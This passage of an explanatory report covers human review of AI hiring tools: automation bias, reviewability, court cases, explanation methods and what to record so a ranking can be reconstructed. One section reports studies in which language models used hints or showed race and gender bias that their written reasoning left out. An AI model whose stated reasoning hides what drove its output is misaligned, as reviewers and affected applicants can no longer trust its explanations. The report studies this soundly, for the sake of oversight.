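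Errors are also hard to find when they are rare. Among the 800 rejections, the manager sees a wrong one about once every 40 files, or every three hours and 20 minutes at five minutes a file. In between, every check confirms that the tool was right, and careful checking starts to feel like a waste of time. A more accurate tool makes the remaining errors even harder to find. If the vendor halved the number of wrongful rejections, the manager would wait nearly seven hours between them, and h would have to be 79 times as large as f for her review to reduce errors.

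Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one sees. A manager who knows that an applicant scored 38 may search the file for reasons, and most files contain some. A career break or an unusual job title then looks like an explanation for the score, when it may have caused the tool to score the applicant wrongly. Anchoring can't be the whole explanation, because the heart sound participants who judged before seeing the AI's answer still deferred to it afterwards.

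A tool's answer can influence a reviewer more when the case is ambiguous. *Large language model assistance for report-based carotid plaque AHA classification* describes doctors using a language model to classify deposits in neck arteries from written reports. With help from the model DeepSeek-R1, junior doctors made their most common mistake in 21 cases, down from 88. But 33 of their 800 readings changed from right to wrong, mostly where the report's wording was vague or the case lay between two categories. Applicants near a cut-off are similar because the evidence for them is mixed, so a small influence can decide the outcome.

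Over time, reviewers may lose the skill they need to disagree with a recommendation. Schlicker and colleagues warn that prolonged use of an accurate system could lead doctors to trust it more and become less able to diagnose without it. They cite a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, in which doctors who were used to having AI during colonoscopies found precancerous growths less often when they worked without it. The study was observational, so something else that changed over the same period may explain the decline.

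There is much less evidence on skill loss in recruitment, but the same mechanism could easily apply there. A new recruiter who has only ever read applications with a score beside them may never learn to assess one without it. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that making people judge first might preserve their skills, though each case would take longer. Preserving skills would be a reason to do this even if it doesn't improve today's decisions.

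### What carries over to routine work

The percentages from these experiments don't apply directly to an employer, mainly because researchers include far more errors than most reviewers would see. The supposed mammogram AI was wrong in 30% of the cases after the first ten, and the heart sound AI was wrong in half of all its cases. The knee AI was wrong in about 9%, compared with 2.5% in the pile of 800. People who see an error every few minutes have more chance to become suspicious, so reviewers could well catch a smaller share of errors in routine work. Fatigue, interruptions and time pressure would probably reduce that share further.

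Other differences suggest that people may catch more wrong recommendations at work than in a laboratory. A doctor in a hospital can examine the patient, order another test or ask a colleague, whereas Schlicker's participants had only a recording, a picture and a few basic details. Laboratory participants also know that nobody will suffer from their mistakes. The Allegheny workers had more information and more at stake, which may partly explain why they coped so well.

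Laboratory studies sometimes give people prepared images, which leaves out errors that arise when the images are made. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* describes an experiment by Edström and colleagues in which 20 people scanned the same five patients themselves. The AI's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on who did the scan. The operators' decisions about biopsies were 69.8% accurate before they saw the AI's answer and 69.2% accurate afterwards. Five patients are too few for a general conclusion, but hiring tools have the same weakness when their input varies. A vendor's test on neatly formatted CVs provides little evidence of how the tool or its reviewer will handle a badly scanned one.

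The hiring studies are also limited by who took part and what they judged. The people in the American study weren't recruiters, and a language model wrote the CVs. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) quotes the study's senior author, Aylin Caliskan, as saying that real hiring data is almost impossible to get. The European participants were professionals, but they chose between short profiles of people who had done sums or played a game, which is very different from reading job applications.

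The more general findings are safer to rely on. Wrong advice made people less accurate than they would have been alone, in tasks as different as reading knee scans and classifying heart sounds. Expertise reduced this effect in some studies but didn't remove it. People were also poor judges of whether wrong advice had affected them. The knee clinicians denied that the AI had misled them, and most of the heart sound participants didn't notice that the AI had stopped working. An employer should therefore give little weight to even a sincere assurance from a manager that she always makes up her own mind.

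## Why review depends on knowing how a recommendation was produced

A manager who catches and corrects a wrong recommendation may still not know why the tool was wrong or whether the same error affected anyone else. To find out, she needs reconstruction, which means working out from records how the tool and the people around it produced a particular recommendation.

### Different faults behind the same score

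Suppose the invented company's tool gives a suitable applicant a score of 58 and ranks her 230th, just below the cut-off at 200. At least five kinds of fault could explain her low rank.

| Fault | Example | Where someone could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Input data | Half of her CV failed to upload | The text the tool received, beside the CV she sent |
| Model | The tool marks people down for career breaks | Scores of similar applicants with and without a break |
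| Cut-off | The company stops at 200 because it has 200 interview slots | The company's reasons for choosing 200 |
| Comparison group | Forty applications above hers are duplicates | The full list of applicants |
| Purpose | The vendor designed the tool for graduates, and she has 15 years' experience | The vendor's instructions |

The dashboard looks the same in all five cases. A manager who reads the whole CV may rightly disagree with the recommendation, but she still won't know whether the company needs to repair the upload, move the cut-off, delete the duplicates or stop using the tool for this job. In the case with the duplicates, the candidate's file and score are correct, but her rank is wrong because she should be 190th.

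Knowing why the tool wrongly rejected one applicant matters most to the others it rejected for the same reason. Suppose the tool drops the second column of any two-column CV, 60 of the 800 rejected applicants used that layout, and 12 of those 60 are suitable. A manager who reads a random 110 of the 800 files will find fewer than three suitable people on average, and she can reinstate only those. Her sample will also contain about eight of the two-column CVs. If her screen shows the text the tool received, she can see that part of each of these CVs is missing. Someone can then pick out all 60, and after five hours of reading she can reinstate all 12 suitable applicants.

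A manager needs to know how an automated score was produced to answer a challenge to it. If a rejected applicant asks why their application scored 58, a manager who has only the score can give her own opinion of the application, but she can't explain how the system reached that number.

### Reviewability

In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) argue that organisations should design their decision processes to be reviewable, meaning that others can examine both individual decisions and the process as a whole. They took the idea from English administrative law, which governs how public bodies make decisions.

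Judges in that field generally review how an official reached a decision rather than whether it was right. They ask whether she considered all the relevant information and nothing irrelevant or inaccurate, whether she left the decision entirely to someone else, and whether she appeared biased. She has no general duty to give reasons.

A reviewer can ask most of these questions about a process that includes a model without understanding the model's mathematics. To find out whether irrelevant information influenced a score, he can look at the factors the designers chose, the training data, the applicant's data and the output the manager relied on. This isn't foolproof, because a factor that seems relevant can be a proxy for an irrelevant one.

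Cobbe and colleagues start their review with the decision to buy or build a system and continue it through to any investigation afterwards, because problems often begin outside the model. In the table, the company's staff chose the cut-off and decided to use a graduate tool for an experienced applicant, so information about the model would not reveal either fault. Organisations may fail to record such choices because nobody thinks they matter, which Cobbe and colleagues call "unwitting opacity". They also warn against recording everything, because important facts can get lost, and against patchy records, which can make a fault seem to lie in the wrong place.

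Cobbe and colleagues' framework is based on legal reasoning, so it doesn't measure how much better reviewable organisations do. They also don't claim that private companies should meet the legal standards for public bodies. Real disputes better show what happens when nobody can reconstruct how a score was produced.

### Houston's teachers

Between 2011 and 2015, the Houston school district judged many of its teachers partly by a score that a private company, SAS, calculated from their students' test results. The score compared the students' progress with the state average. The district used these scores to decide which teachers were ineffective, and it aimed to keep no more than 15% of those teachers. Nine teachers and their union sued.

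According to the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), SAS kept its software secret even from the district, which did not check the scores or pay anyone else to check them. The district conceded that teachers could not replicate their own scores. The teachers' expert also failed to replicate them, despite having far more access to the code than any teacher.

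The scores depended on one another, so an error about one teacher could alter every other teacher's score. A teacher whose own data was perfect could still have a wrong score, and she needed the data behind everybody's scores to check hers. Even if she proved a mistake, the district wouldn't promptly correct it. It would have had to pay SAS to rerun the whole analysis, which might have changed all the other teachers' results.

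The court considered separately whether the scores measured good teaching well enough to be a rational basis for decisions and whether SAS had calculated a given teacher's score correctly. The teachers lost on the first question because the US Constitution allows governments to use "blunt tools". The court refused to dismiss their claim on the second because they had no meaningful way to check the calculation. It relied on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs over drug tests and couldn't have the samples retested, because the samples no longer existed.

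The district replied that the score was only one factor, which an officer at a dismissal hearing could disregard. The court found it hard to believe that an officer could freely disregard the number the district used to define ineffective teachers. A hearing before a human didn't solve the problem, because the teacher had no way to show the officer an error in the score.

The ruling let the claim continue but didn't resolve it. The district settled in October 2017 and paid $237,000 in legal fees, according to American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017). According to *Federal Suit Settlement*, from the national teachers' union AFT, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over these scores as long as the teachers couldn't independently test or challenge them. The claim depended on constitutional protection for public employees' jobs,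 so an applicant rejected by a private company couldn't bring the same claim.

### Airline passengers and Dutch parents

The Court of Justice of the European Union has linked human review more directly to understanding the system. EU countries screen air passengers' booking data for possible links to terrorism and serious crime. Staff in a passenger information unit must individually review every match before passing it on. The court's *Ligue des droits humains* (2022) interprets the directive that governs this screening and lets the units check the data against "pre-determined" criteria.

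The court held that this wording rules out self-learning systems that can change their own criteria, or the weight of each criterion, without human intervention or review. It also reasoned that people might be unable to tell why such a system had flagged a passenger, which could make the individual review redundant. Staff have to look for discriminatory results as well as innocent people who were flagged. They may be able to judge from a booking whether a passenger seems suspicious, but they would find it much harder to tell whether the match was discriminatory without knowing what caused it.

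Verfassungsblog (2023) calls the exact scope of this prohibition debatable. A model that stays fixed after training doesn't change its own criteria, so the prohibition may not cover it, even if its matches are just as hard to understand. The judgment also concerns only one directive and doesn't prohibit such models in hiring.

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes a model that the Dutch tax authority used to score childcare benefit applications for risk. Officials manually reviewed the applications with high scores but received no information about why the scores were high. One of the risk factors was not having Dutch nationality.

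An official could check a family's income and childcare costs, but the family's records wouldn't show that the model had selected them partly because of their nationality. Even if she judged every file fairly, she would still investigate foreign families more often than their circumstances justified. To discover this, she would have needed to know how the model selected cases.

### What an official should ask about a tool

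The *Tameside* duty of inquiry, which Huq applies to AI advice, could push public authorities to find out such things. In the original case, a newly elected council dropped an approved plan to replace its grammar schools, so it had to select pupils for them in very little time. Teachers had threatened not to cooperate. The education secretary thought the council was being unreasonable and ordered it to carry out the old plan.

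Lord Diplock considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The minister knew about the teachers' threat, but he hadn't established whether the council could run a reasonable selection without them. An official with a high risk score is in a similar position, because she has a warning but may not know how much it means.

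The duty is fairly weak, because courts mostly let the authority decide how far to inquire. Paul Craig, a legal scholar, questions whether this standard is demanding enough for AI and suggests closer scrutiny where fundamental rights are at risk. Huq thinks the existing standard is adequate, because heavy reliance on a system can make information about its reliability central to a rational decision. Browne Jacobson's *AI in local decision making* warns that an authority may struggle in court if it can't explain where its key inputs came from or how good they were.

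Courts may not adopt Huq's argument. Even if they do, the argument concerns whether a system is suitable and reliable, which an authority could largely establish by testing it properly, and wouldn't necessarily require the authority to be able to reconstruct every recommendation. Court proceedings may also be a poor way to examine these systems. According to Mondaq's *AI and public law*, the Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms, has acknowledged this concern and announced a project on automated decisions in the public sector.

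### Deciding again, or testing in bulk

For a single applicant, what the tool got wrong may matter little if a manager reads the whole application and makes up her own mind. Someone wrongly rejected wants an interview, and a fresh decision will probably get them one sooner than an investigation of the tool's error would.

It is harder to make a fresh decision about a place in a ranking. The company rejected the applicant in place 230 because it preferred 200 other people, so somebody would have to read all 1,000 files to repeat the whole comparison. Comparing her only with the person in place 200 is much quicker, but it assumes that the ranking has identified the right person to compare her with. The manager's file may also have the same fault as the tool's. If half of the CV never reached the company, the manager will read only the half that the tool read. And if one of the 12 suitable people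 with two-column CVs appeals, a fresh decision about that person does not help the other 11.

A company can also test the tool's results across many applicants, which is better for finding some faults, such as the bias in the American hiring experiment. But rare faults are hard to see in averages. If failed uploads affect three applicants in 1,000, correcting them changes the share who advance by at most 0.3 percentage points, which nobody would notice. Similarly, the Houston scores could be related to teachers' effectiveness on average even if one teacher's score was wrong.

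When a test finds a disparity, someone still has to explain it. If 12.5% of older applicants reach the top 200 and 25% of younger ones do, the cause could be the model, the way the tool reads long CVs, or the use of a graduate-recruitment tool for a senior job. Tracing a few cases back to their inputs is often the quickest way to tell, so the company needs both bulk tests and a way to reconstruct individual recommendations.

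### Human reasoning is also hard to reconstruct

It may seem unfair to expect a tool to be easier to explain than a manager. People often don't know what influenced them, as with the clinicians who denied that the knee AI had misled them. A company that can't reconstruct how its managers reached a decision could reasonably ask why it should have to reconstruct how a tool produced a score.

Cobbe and colleagues point out that administrative law developed to deal with opaque human decisions. Judges can't see inside an official's mind, so they examine the process and information behind a decision. People can examine a tool in the same way, without a complete account of its internal workings.

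The timing of the evidence also matters. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, points out that US courts judge a government agency's decision on the grounds it gave when it acted, and treat reasons supplied later as suspect. Brandes argues that a later account may be accurate, but a reader can't distinguish it from a rationalisation. This applies as much to a manager who explains a rejection six months later as to a vendor.

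In one respect, a tool is easier to investigate than a manager, who can't reread a CV as if she had never seen it. If the company still has the application and the version of the model that scored it, someone can remove the career break and score the application again.

### Trade secrets

A vendor may refuse to reveal how its tool works. In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The credit agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" and claimed that trade secrecy protected it from saying more. An Austrian court found that she still couldn't understand how the agency had reached her score.

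An expert appointed by another Austrian court thought the woman who was scored needed at least the data about her, the formula, the value she received for each factor and the ranges of data that receive the same value. To let her check that information, the agency would also have to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. As in Houston, checking one person's score would involve looking at other people's scores.

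The Court of Justice of the European Union gave a less technical answer, according to its press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. It may be appropriate to tell her how different data would have changed the result. Handing over an algorithm isn't enough, because most people couldn't understand it. If the company believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's protected data, it must show that information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

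Under this ruling, a trade secret may limit what the applicant sees, but it doesn't prevent a regulator or court from checking the score. The Houston court, by contrast, thought SAS could keep its secrets, but that a public employer shouldn't base dismissals on secret scores if doing so denied teachers due process.

An employer can have a duty to explain a score even if only its vendor knows how the tool produced it. Cobbe and colleagues therefore want buyers to have ways to audit suppliers or compel them to provide information. A small employer may lack the bargaining power to get such terms in a contract. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) concludes that large technology companies have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems.

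### When an explanation isn't enough

Some tools generate an explanation for each score. One common method, feature attribution, takes the difference between an applicant's score and the average score and assigns part of it to each item in her application. If the average is 45 and she scored 58, the method might add 20 points for skills and 3 for her interview, and subtract 10 for a career break. Another method, the counterfactual explanation, looks for a change that would have led to a different result. Without the break she would have scored 68, which would have been enough to advance if the last applicant to advance, in place 200, scored 60.

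These explanations can be useful. If the manager sees ten points taken off for a career break that she knows the applicant never had, she has probably found an input error. But neither explanation would reveal the duplicate applications, the reason for the cut-off or the unsuitable purpose.

They also explain an applicant's score, but the company based its decision on her rank. If it removed the penalty for career breaks only for her, she would advance, but if it did so for everyone, other people's scores would rise too, and a score of 68 might no longer be enough. An explanation method designed for rankings can instead compare two applicants or describe what determines the whole order. Comparing her with someone just above the cut-off is often the most helpful, though 229 people rank above her and a different comparison might suggest a different reason.

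Tools based on large language models can explain their output in ordinary sentences, but the explanation may leave out what influenced that output. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic added hints to test questions. When the models used a hint to reach an answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned it only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's only 39%.

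In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Karvonen and Marks found that language models' hiring recommendations differed by race and gender when the prompts included realistic details about the employer, with gaps of up to 12% in interview rates. The models' written reasoning showed no sign of this.

Newer models may mention such influences more often, but both studies found the influence by changing the input and comparing the outputs. An employer can run the same check on a disputed recommendation only if it has kept the input and can still use the same model.

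EU law gives people a right to an explanation even when a human made the decision. Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions based on the output of most Annex III high-risk systems, if the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the main elements of the decision and, in the words Brandes quotes, "the role of the AI system in the decision-making procedure". The GDPR right in the Austrian case guarantees an explanation only for solely automated decisions.

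An applicant whom the manager rejected after reading the whole file might therefore have a right to an explanation under Article 86. The company wouldn't have to publish the model. But to describe the tool's role truthfully, it would have to know whether the manager saw the ranking before reading the file, and ideally whether the ranking changed the manager's mind. The company couldn't learn either from an explanation of the score.

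A legal duty to explain doesn't guarantee a useful explanation. Brandes examined 25 statements that online platforms had filed under a separate EU law after restricting content or accounts. Eighteen had no free-text explanation of why the item broke the rule. The sample is small, and a language model did the coding before Brandes checked it. Still, employers could easily produce equally uninformative explanations.

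### How much each reviewer needs

In the passenger data case, the EU court gave different people different degrees of access. Passengers must be able to understand how the criteria and programs work well enough to decide whether to go to court, but the authorities don't necessarily have to reveal the criteria at that stage. A court that reviews the decision must be able to examine the criteria and how the programs apply them. The unit's data protection officer has access to all the data the unit processes. Similar levels of access would make sense in hiring.

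The manager needs the least information. With five minutes per file, she can't investigate a model, and a long technical report would probably distract her from the application. She needs to see what the tool received, what its score is supposed to predict, how close the applicant is to the cut-off and which faults the company already knows about. She can then notice a missing page or a senior applicant in a graduate ranking, and report it to someone who can investigate.

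An appeal body handles fewer cases and has to answer a particular person's objection, so it needs to reconstruct her case in detail. It should know which data and which version of the model produced the score, where the cut-off was, who else was in the ranking and what the manager did. It should also be able to correct errors and have the tool recalculate her score and place. If the vendor claims secrecy, the appeal body needs confidential access. If it can't find out where the score came from, it should decide on the application without the score.

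An auditor needs records for all 1,000 applicants so that she can look for patterns, but she seldom needs to know why one applicant scored 58. She also needs the company's test results and its reasons for buying the tool and choosing the cut-off. Because complete records can still be false, she should reconstruct some individual cases too. When Brandes tested automatic checks on invented decision records, a false record passed every check. The auditor could run 50 past applications through the same version of the model and compare the results with the scores on file.

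## What to record so that a ranking can be reconstructed

An auditor can rerun 50 old applications only if the company kept the right data when it first scored them, before anyone knew which applicants would complain. For each decision, an organisation keeps a decision record of the inputs, the output, the rule it applied, the reviewer, the reasons and how the decision can be challenged. Reconstructing a ranking takes more than a record for each applicant, because each applicant's place depends on everyone else in the list.

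Cobbe and colleagues divide the process into commissioning a system, building the model, making decisions and investigating them. Different people usually hold the evidence for each stage, so a company has to arrange beforehand who will keep what.

### Before anyone applies

When the invented company buys its tool, it should write down which jobs the tool is for, who approved the purchase, which uses the vendor's instructions rule out, and why the company chose a cut-off of 200. This takes a page or two. Without this record, an investigator who finds a graduate tool ranking senior applicants can't tell whether someone accepted that risk or nobody checked. The reason for the cut-off can also go out of date. If the company chose 200 because it had 200 interview slots and it now has 250, it should probably change the cut-off.

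The vendor holds most of the evidence about training and testing. The company needs at least a description of the training data, test results for different groups of applicants, a list of known faults and the number of the version the vendor tested. Good results for version 4.1 may not apply to version 4.2, so an accuracy figure in a brochure is of little use if nobody knows which version produced it.

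One tool can have several version numbers. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with the bank Intesa Sanpaolo, and their paper, *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, describes a five-stage hiring process. Software extracts the text from CVs and job descriptions, converts it into lists of numbers, scores how well each CV matches the job and produces a shortlist, and a person then makes the final decision. The fault with two-column CVs is in text extraction, the first stage, so the scoring model could pass every test while the tool still rejected suitable people.

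The vendor may not have all this evidence either. A vendor that builds its tool on another company's language model is still responsible under the AI Act for the finished hiring system. Punzi and colleagues warn that the model's supplier may not give the vendor enough technical information to show that the system complies, and that the employer may then struggle to oversee the tool.

### Reproducing one applicant's place

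In another hiring round, the company rejects an applicant who scored 71 and came 230th. To reconstruct that result, it would need the following.

| What to keep | Example | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Input snapshot | The CV she sent and the text the tool extracted from it | Nobody can tell whether part of her CV went missing |
| Model and software versions | Scoring model 4.2, CV reader 1.9 | A rerun may use a different model, so a different score proves nothing |
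| Settings | The weight the recruiter gave to adaptability | A change in the weights can look like a fault in the model |
| Score | 71, with the time of scoring | An investigator has nothing to compare a rerun with |
| Full pool | All 1,000 scores, and the applications that a filter removed | Nobody can work out why 71 meant place 230 |
| Cut-off | The top 200 | Nobody can tell whether place 230 should have led to a rejection |
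| Tie-breaking rule | Alphabetical by surname | Nobody can check the order of people with equal scores |
| Screen | An amber label, with her answers hidden until the manager clicked | Nobody can tell what might have influenced the manager |
| Reviewer's action and reasons | Opened at 14:02, rejected at 14:07 for lack of budget experience | The company can't show that anyone assessed her application |

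The full pool is easy to forget because the applicant's own file looks complete without it. Suppose the tool scores her on Monday, when 780 people have applied. There are 172 people with higher scores, and seven others with 71 whose surnames come before hers. By Friday's deadline another 220 people have applied, and there are now 217 people with higher scores and 12 ahead of her on 71. Her place is

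1 + the number of people with higher scores + the number of tied people placed ahead of her

so she was 1 + 172 + 7 = 180th on Monday and is 1 + 217 + 12 = 230th on Friday. Her CV and her score haven't changed, but she has gone from advancing to being 30 places below the cut-off.

The company therefore has to save the list as it stood at the time of the decision. If 35 people above her withdraw the following week, the live dashboard will show her in place 195, and her rejection will look like a mistake. Saving the list also matters while the manager is working, because she takes about two weeks to read 1,000 files and may see a different order each morning if the list keeps updating.

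The tie-breaking rule can decide who advances. If scores are whole numbers from 0 to 100, a pool of 1,000 applicants must contain many ties. Suppose the top 200 advance, and 12 people with 73 points occupy places 193 to 204. If the software breaks ties alphabetically, the company rejects the four whose surnames come last. Probably nobody intended this, and it may disadvantage some ethnic groups. If the software has no tie-breaking rule, the database may return tied applicants in a different order each time, and nobody can reproduce the list even with every score on record.

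Some tools also adjust scores to the applicant pool, for example by giving the best candidate 100. The score of 71 then depends on who else applied, much as each Houston teacher's score depended on the others.

To save work, the company can store the versions, settings, cut-off, tie-breaking rule and list once for each round, since they are the same for everybody. Only the input, the score, the screen and the manager's decision need a separate entry for each applicant.

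### What the manager saw and did

The company should save the dashboard's version and the data it displayed, or just a screenshot. Otherwise, if it redesigns the dashboard in May, nobody looking at it in June can tell whether the manager saw the amber label before she read the CV in March.

The log should also record when the manager opened each file and what she decided, even when she agreed with the tool. CEN's draft international standard on AI logging, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), gives a "user override event" as an example of something to log. But if a tool logs only overrides, a manager who accepts a recommendation after reading the file carefully looks the same in the log as one who accepts it without opening the file. Opening times help to distinguish the two, although a manager can leave a file open without reading it.

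A log may also fail to identify the reviewer. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company that set up a system to trace each use of its language model. The system recorded which customer organisation had used the model, but not who had overseen the result. Such a log could show that someone at the invented company rejected the applicant, but not whether it was the trained manager or a temp covering for her.

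The manager's reasons have to be specific enough for someone to dispute. "Not a good fit" could apply to anybody, but an applicant can contest "no experience of managing a budget" by pointing to page two of her CV. Writing reasons for 800 rejections at 30 seconds each takes nearly seven hours, in addition to the 67 hours of reading. Requiring reasons only when the manager overrides the tool would save most of those seven hours, but it would also mean the manager could finish fastest by agreeing with the tool.

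The company should also record any later investigation, including what the applicant objected to, which version of the tool the investigator reran, what she found and who else might have been affected. If the manager passed the case to a specialist, the same record should include the specialist's answer. The investigator should add corrections without overwriting anything. If she finds a missing page and replaces the score of 71 with 78, nobody will later understand why the company rejected the applicant.

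### Replaying a score and tracing it

An investigator can examine how the tool produced a score of 71 by replay or by tracing. Replay means running the same input through the same system again and comparing the results. Tracing means following the recorded inputs, versions and rules to see what went into the score, which doesn't require running anything.

Suppose half of an applicant's CV failed to upload. Replaying the saved input gives 71 again, which could easily convince the company that nothing went wrong. Someone who traces the score compares the extracted text with the CV the applicant sent and finds that half is missing, but has to run the tool again with the whole CV to learn how much this mattered.

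Exact replay is simple for a fixed formula, which gives the same answer each time. It is harder for a tool that uses a language model, partly because the score depends on all the text the model receives, called the prompt. The prompt includes the vendor's instructions and the job description as well as the CV. Some tools also search documents, such as the company's role descriptions, and add relevant passages. If someone edits one of those documents in April, a rerun of a March application in May will use a different prompt. The company therefore has to save the exact text the model received.

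Language models also usually choose each word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the model should always choose the most probable word. Results can still vary at zero because servers process many requests together, and the mix of requests can change the order of the arithmetic, which changes the rounding. If two words are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model chooses, and then everything it writes after that.

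The model may also change without the employer knowing. A vendor's software may request a model by a general name, which the supplier can redirect to a newer version without telling the vendor's customers. Recording the exact version solves this only if outsiders can still run that version, which they can't once the supplier retires it, unless it was released for download.

In 2026, exact replay depends largely on who runs the model. A vendor that runs a downloadable model on its own machines can replay a ranking exactly if it freezes the model, software and hardware and uses calculation methods that always round the same way, which may be slower. A vendor that rents access to someone else's model usually can't guarantee exact replay. Systems in which several AI agents pass tasks to one another are harder even to trace. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) points out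 that no single log captures the complete decision in such a system, because the evidence is spread across the agents.

If exact replay is impossible but the model is still available, the company can run the same input many times. Suppose 50 reruns give scores from 67 to 76. The recorded 71 is then plausible, but a recorded 90 would need an explanation. If 15 of the 50 reruns give at least 74, the applicant would have reached the top 200 about 30% of the time, assuming everyone else's score stayed the same. Her rejection was then partly bad luck, which a single rerun giving 71 would not have shown.

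### What a reader must be able to do with the record

In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes proposes a general standard for the record of a single decision. The record must be true, and a reader who has only the record and the material it cites must be able to explain the result, see the limits of what it establishes, repeat the decision or see why that isn't possible, and challenge it.

Brandes derives ten questions from these uses and argues that if the record leaves any one of them unanswered, at least one use becomes impossible. The table gives possible answers for the applicant ranked 230th.

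| Question, in short | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| What did someone assert, and who? | The tool recommended rejecting her |
| Why was the matter not already settled? | She was close to the cut-off, and the manager could override the tool |
| What material did the decision use? | Her CV, the extracted text, her score and the saved list |
| Who or what decided? | The hiring manager |
| Which rule applied, and how? | The top 200 advance, plus anyone else who meets all the essential criteria, and she lacked budget experience |
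| What was the result, and how far does it extend? | Rejection for this job in this round |
| What does the result not establish? | That she is unsuitable for other jobs |
| What must remain true for the result to hold? | Her CV was complete and the list had no duplicates |
| Can someone repeat the decision? | Her place yes, her score approximately, the manager's judgement no |
| How can she challenge it? | She can report missing data or a factual error to the appeals panel |

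In hiring, it is easy to overlook the question of what a result doesn't establish. When someone applies for another job, a recruiter can read "rejected" in the database as "unsuitable", even though the first decision may only have meant that 200 other people scored higher. Brandes thinks an ordinary log entry is enough when nothing was in doubt, such as when an applicant fails a fixed rule about the right to work.

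Brandes also tested how many defects software can find in such records. The test used three invented records, about a label in a dataset, the release of an image and a change in a clinical trial registry. Brandes made 164 copies, each with a single defect. A basic format check caught all 51 copies that lacked a required section, but none of the other 113, which had defects such as an empty field or two parts that contradicted each other. Three stricter checks caught the rest.

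These numbers don't measure how often such checks would work in practice, because Brandes designed both the checks and the defects. A more informative result is that the format check accepted a record in which all 19 fields that should answer the ten questions were blank. The example records supplied with the format also passed all four checks, although they gave the same generic instructions for challenging five very different kinds of decision. An employer's software may therefore report that 1,000 records are complete even if they all contain the same sentence.

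In the false record that passed every check, Brandes had changed a dissenting vote to agreement and described the decision as unanimous. The record alone could not reveal this, but comparing it with the voting platform's log would have. Similarly, a hiring manager could write "read in full" about a file she never opened. Another of Brandes's records truthfully described a decision that misapplied its own rule. A reader could discover that error by applying the rule again, just as someone could notice that the company had rejected an applicant ranked 190th when the top 200 should have advanced.

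The 25 real statements of reasons, which platforms filed after restricting content or accounts, left similar gaps. The official database has no field for four of the ten questions: why the matter was in doubt, what the restriction depends on, whether anyone can repeat the decision and how to challenge it. Platforms could have answered these in free text, but only two of the 25 statements addressed any of them. One platform entered "VIDE", French for "empty", in a required field for the facts. The law requires platforms to tell the affected user separately how to seek redress, so these users may have received more information than the database contains.

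### When staff alter the records

Record-keeping can also change how people behave. In *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) surveyed 100 people who manage, build or use algorithmic systems. They first recruited 400 professionals with software experience through Prolific, an online research platform, then invited those who said they had worked with or managed such systems to complete the full survey.

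As Brandes summarises the results, most respondents who said record-keeping had changed their organisation thought the change was positive. But some described colleagues adjusting the timing or content of records, putting events into favourable categories, or falsifying records. In one account, staff changed records in bulk before an audit and changed them back afterwards. Respondents came from an online panel and described their own workplaces, so the survey can't show how common this is, but it shows that an auditor shouldn't assume the records are honest.

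If the system timestamps entries automatically and nobody can edit old ones, staff can't quietly change records before an audit. But these measures don't stop a manager from entering something false, and they can't show that the log is complete. Brandes cites work by Zhao and colleagues showing that no log can do this if only the organisation under audit writes it.

The best protection is a second record that the reviewer doesn't control. The vendor's server may show that the manager had a file open for four seconds, while the email system shows when the rejection went out. The applicant has her own copy of the CV. An auditor who compares these records with the manager's entries for even 20 applicants has a reasonable chance of noticing if false entries are common. If one entry in ten is false, a random sample of 20 will include at least one false entry about 88% of the time.

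### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act requires much less than this. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring by the provider and the deployer. For most systems, including hiring tools, the article doesn't specify what the logs must contain.

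The EU AI Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification. Those logs must include the period of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, an unfinished compliance page, wrongly presents a similar list as the minimum for all high-risk systems. An employer that made the same mistake might think the Act requires its hiring tool to record who reviewed each applicant.

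Other interpretations of the Act also go further than its text. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), which describes an automated compliance checker, treats the system's identity, the time, the input, the output, the operator and any risk flags as mandatory fields. It also checks for logs that aren't linked to the system's version well enough to reproduce the result. A log could pass these tests and still omit the pool or the cut-off, so it might show that the applicant scored 71 but not why she lost.

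Keeping a log is a separate duty from human oversight, as *Agentic process evidence* (2026) points out. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a log can satisfy the recording duty and still be useless as evidence that effective oversight was possible. Part of the problem, according to *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, is that logs typically cover inputs, outputs, versions and errors, whereas many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercises.

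Two draft standards may make the recording duty more concrete. The European draft, prEN 18229-1, comes from the standards body CEN and covers the logging of AI systems. Since 28 May 2026 it has been at the enquiry stage, in which national standards bodies comment and vote, and publication is planned for 30 May 2027. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that the European draft relies on the international draft, ISO/IEC 24970, which reached the final-draft stage this spring.

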